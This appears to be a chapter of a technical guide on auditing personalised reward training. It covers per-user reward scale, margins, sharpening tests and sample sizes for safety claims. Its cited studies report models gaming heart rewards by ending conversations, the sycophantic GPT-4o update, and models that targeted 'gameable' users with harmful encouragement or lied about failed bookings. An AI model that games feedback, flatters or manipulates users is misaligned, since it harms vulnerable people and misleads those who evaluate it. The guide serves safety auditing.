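### Why the average misleads

Suppose that preference gaps on the diet question follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most gaps are then modest and a few are very large. Let the median gap be 2 and the standard deviation of the logarithm be 1. (These numbers are illustrative, and a builder has to measure the real distribution.)

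The average gap is 3.3, so the average margin is 5 − 3.3 = 1.7, which looks safe. But 18% of users have a gap above 5 and therefore a negative margin. With the same β and reference odds as before, the trained policy gives the harmful answer more often than the safe one once the gap exceeds 9.6. On the logarithmic scale, that point is

(log 9.6 − log 2) / 1 = 1.57

standard deviations above the median, and about 6% of users lie beyond it. In a service with a million users, that is nearly 60,000 people.

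### Sharpening the rewards

The scores in the first test come from today's reward models. A user's rewards can grow when the builder trains the reward model for longer or the user supplies more unanimous choices. The next test therefore multiplies every personal reward by 2, 5 and 10 and recalculates the margins. In the example population, the results are:

| Personal rewards multiplied by | Users with a negative margin | Users more likely to get the harmful answer than the safe one |
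|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 41% | 19% |
| 5 | 76% | 52% |
| 10 | 92% | 77% |

The figures are pessimistic because every user in this example prefers the harmful answer to some degree. If a user prefers the safe answer, multiplying the rewards increases the margin.

For each user who prefers the harmful answer, the builder can also calculate the multiplier on the user's rewards that brings the margin to zero, which is λ · harm gap / preference gap. It is 5 for A, so A's rewards could grow fivefold before the penalty stopped being enough. It is 0.42 for B, so B's rewards would have to shrink by more than half for the penalty to be enough.

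The multiplier must be applied to the raw rewards, before any bound. With the sigmoid bound from earlier and λ = 2, A's margin falls from 1.76 to 1.01 when the raw rewards grow tenfold, and B's stays at about 1. Neither margin can fall below 1. If a user fails this test in a system with a bounded reward, the builder has probably made λ too small or put the bound in the wrong place.

If the builder standardises each user's rewards, the multiplier cancels out and the test is uninformative. A more useful test keeps the mean and standard deviation fixed and stretches one preference gap at a time, as a badly extrapolating reward model might. The diet question's standardised gap was 6.7 for both users, and a weight of 9.0 was enough to keep the harmful answer rare. Doubling the gap to 13.4 lowers the margin to −4.4.

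### What to measure after training

The builder can now sort users by reward scale, using the median gap on ordinary pairs as described earlier, and divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles. In the example population, where users differ only in scale, the formula for the trained policy predicts these rates:

| Users, by reward scale | Average chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Lowest five deciles | 0.02% |
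| Sixth and seventh deciles | 0.1% |
| Eighth decile | 0.4% |
| Ninth decile | 2.7% |
| Top decile | 61% |
| All users | 6.5% |

Nearly all the harm is in the top decile of users. A mixed benchmark could hide even the 6.5% rate. If one prompt in 100 resembled the diet question and the model answered the rest safely, the overall rate would be 0.065%. Sorting users by scale misses those whose gaps are usually normal but whose rewards are extreme on a few prompts, so the builder should also sort by smallest margin.

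A builder needs to report harmful output alongside two other measurements for each decile. One is over-refusal, the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model declines. If the builder raises λ to protect the top decile, over-refusal will probably rise first among users with small reward scales.

The other measure is the user's satisfaction with safe responses. Overall satisfaction is a poor measure because a user who likes harmful answers is more satisfied when the model gives them. The builder should discard the harmful responses, then measure how often the user prefers the personalised model's answers to the reference policy's. New choices by the user are the best evidence, since the policy has learned to score well on the personal reward used in training, which makes that reward unreliable for this test.

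Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, show how a satisfaction measure can rise for a poor reason. They trained a Llama model at Meta partly on the predicted chance that a user would react to a message with a heart. In a live trial, the most strongly optimised version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone became more cheerful, but it also learned to end conversations, because users often leave a heart when they do so themselves. It said "bye" in 2.8% of messages instead of 0.7%, sometimes repeatedly.

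OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also did well on average measures. According to OpenAI, the small trials before launch measured aggregate ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the trial users liked it. OpenAI's initial account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

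OpenAI believes that the reward it added for user ratings helped weaken its main reward signal. The added reward pooled ratings from all users, so the episode can't show that one person's extreme reward outweighed a penalty.

### Harm that reaches only a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a clearer case of harm that doesn't show up in averages. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them to give in to these temptations, while giving the other 98% appropriate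 advice.

After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When every user was gameable, the team made safety data up to 75% of the training mix, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In a booking task, though, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

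This experiment used one policy for all users and no harm penalty, so it doesn't test the sum r_u − λc. Its main lesson for an audit is to test with the same user information the deployed model will receive. Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be worse if a separate model is trained for each user, but they didn't test this.

In a follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) compared 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They made half the simulated users gameable, scored how harmful the model's behaviour was toward each half from 1 to 10, and used the difference between the two scores as their measure. An audit can compare harmfulness scores for users in the top and bottom deciles of reward scale in the same way.

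In the therapy setting, larger models showed a smaller difference (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). When users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, the correlation was +0.81, so larger models were worse. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict the result, but scores on a sycophancy benchmark predicted it in the advice setting, where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. A builder therefore can't assume that a larger model, or one with good benchmark scores, will be safer after training on user feedback.

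Eshuijs and colleagues also found that some models earned high rewards from gameable users by improving things like tone while keeping their answers fairly harmless. The simulated users wanted encouragement, but they also responded to how the model spoke to them. User B may likewise accept a safe answer if it is direct enough.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a builder tests n independent responses and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

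p ≈ 3 / n

If none of 100 sampled responses is harmful, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as 3%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 responses with none harmful, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If one of n responses is harmful, the limit is about 4.7/n.

A safety test supports claims only about what the builder sampled. If 3,000 responses for one user are all harmless, the builder can say that this user's rate of harmful responses is probably below 0.1% on similar prompts. If the builder instead samples one response for each of 3,000 users and all are harmless, the 0.1% limit applies only to the average rate across users. Even if one user in 2,000 got a harmful response every time, this second test would find no harmful responses 22% of the time.

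Small trials are even less informative. In the example population, a trial with ten randomly chosen users has a 55% chance of including none of the 6% who probably get the harmful answer. With 50 users, the chance is only 5%.

To claim a rate below 1% in all ten deciles, the builder needs more than 300 clean responses in each, because ten tests give ten chances of a wrong conclusion. Testing each decile at 99.5% confidence keeps the total risk below 5%. The upper limit on the rate after n clean responses is then about 5.3/n, so the builder needs 530 clean responses per decile, or 5,300 in total. Repeated samples from the same prompt or user aren't independent, so they count for less.

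Sampling alone can't confirm very low rates for each user. The formula predicts that A gets the harmful diet about once in 5,400 answers, and checking this would take some 16,000 clean responses. Calculating the margins takes much less work, so it makes sense to calculate them for every user and sample most heavily where they are smallest.

### Personal context and personal reward models

An assistant can become less safe for particular users even without any personal reward. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PS-Bench, which sends an assistant the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user's earlier conversations. The memories concern ordinary things such as hobbies, work and plans. The team combined five memory systems with five language models, and harmful answers were more common with the memories in every combination.

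The relative increase in harmful answers ranged from 15.8% for GPT-4o-mini with one memory system (from 23.1% of requests to 26.8%) to 243.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 9.0% to 30.9%). When the team added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the model treats the memories as evidence of an innocent purpose.

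Since the team didn't train any personal reward, these results can't show that preferences outweighed a penalty, but they do suggest memories as another possible cause of harmful answers. If a system uses both memories and personal rewards, the audit should run each harmful request with memories on and off. If the harmful answers stop when memories are off, raising λ may be the wrong fix.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reward model that already ranked safe responses well and fine-tuned a copy for each user. On two of their three datasets, the personalized models' accuracy on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench fell by up to 20%. Accuracy hardly changed on the third dataset, where users mostly agreed with each other.

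The two datasets where safety accuracy fell contain simulated preferences, and the team trained no policy and subtracted no harm penalty. The fall shows that a personal reward model can come to prefer unsafe responses, even if it starts from a safe reward model. The penalty then has to offset those preferences, and whether it can depends on their size, which accuracy can't measure.

Dong's team also recommends reporting accuracy for each user. One simulated user in their data agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and a pooled model failed to capture that user's preferences.

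### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary the scale of personal rewards while holding a harm penalty fixed.

Several projects have varied the penalty instead. *BSO* (2026) tested penalties from 5 to 50 on a model with half a billion parameters and reports that small penalties barely improved harmlessness, while penalties of 40 or more made the model too cautious and gave worse results. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a weight that moved between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety training) unsafe. A fixed weight of 30 made all the answers safe but greatly reduced the helpfulness scores of many. The weight tests by *TherapyGym* and Hao and colleagues, described earlier, also left the scale of the other rewards unchanged.

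These tests don't fully replace the missing one. They changed only the penalty, whereas larger personal rewards weaken both λ and β. They also used rewards on the same scale for every user.

Han's experiment comes closest to testing whether safety keeps priority for every user. The team held the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on the heart reward to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 0.3, which has the same effect as tripling the reward, increased the loss of helpfulness from 4% to 16%, while the loss of safety was similar at both weights. However, all users shared one heart reward, which was a probability and so couldn't exceed 1. The team also trained for safety and for hearts on separate sets of prompts, so the two rewards rarely conflicted on the same response.

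A direct experiment could work as follows:

1. Train personal reward models for a few hundred users, some simulated with known tastes and some real. Rescale them so that everyone has the same median gap on ordinary pairs.
2. Multiply the rewards by 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and train a policy at each setting with the same λ, β, harm model and prompts.
3. Repeat the runs with a sigmoid bound applied after the multiplier, and with λ large enough for the bound.
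4. Repeat the original runs with λ and β multiplied by the same factor as the rewards. In theory this cancels the change in scale.
5. Have people who don't know the settings judge harm, over-refusal and satisfaction within safe responses for each user.

If scale is the cause, harmful answers will increase with the multiplier in step 2 but not in steps 3 and 4. According to the formula, a user in the example with a preference gap of 2 should become more likely to get the harmful answer than the safe one at a multiplier of about 4.8. If harmful answers also increase in step 4, the larger rewards are probably making training unstable.

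Harm might also stay low in step 2. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a policy trained only on its own responses can't easily learn harmful behaviour that it rarely produces. If so, the formula overstates the danger for a well-trained reference policy, at least in runs of ordinary length. The experiment should therefore include reference policies that produce harmful answers at different rates.

An 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant increase in harmful responses from 1% to 3% requires about 770 independent responses at each setting. The first step that takes the least compute is best-of-n sampling, which requires no policy training. The builder can generate one set of responses, multiply the rewards by each factor and see which response ranks highest each time.

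### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A few users have negative margins on many prompts | Their rewards are on a larger scale | Compare their gaps on ordinary pairs with other users' |
| A user's ordinary gaps are normal, but a few margins are far below zero | The reward model is extrapolating | Add safe responses in the style the user likes, and ask the user to judge similar pairs |
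| Most users fail on the same prompt | The harm score is wrong, or someone mislabelled a response | Have people label the responses again |
| A user with a bounded reward fails the sharpening test | λ is too small, or the bound is in the wrong place | Record the lowest and highest personal reward that enters the sum |
| All margins are positive, but the trained policy gives harmful answers | The policy writes responses unlike those in the test set | Score its harmful answers and add them to the set |
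| Harmful answers disappear when memories are off | Personal context makes the request look innocent | Test the reference policy with the same memories |
| Harm becomes more common as best-of-n uses more samples | A harmful response has the highest combined score | Recalculate the margin for the winning response |
| Users with small reward scales get more needless refusals | The builder set λ for the users with the largest rewards | Bound the personal rewards, lower λ and measure refusals again |
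| Satisfaction rises overall but not within safe responses | Users are rewarding harmful answers | Compare the harm rate among the answers they rated highest |
| Safe answers barely differ between users | β is too high for the bounded reward, or the sigmoid's reference response is too weak | Lower β, or centre the sigmoid on a better response |
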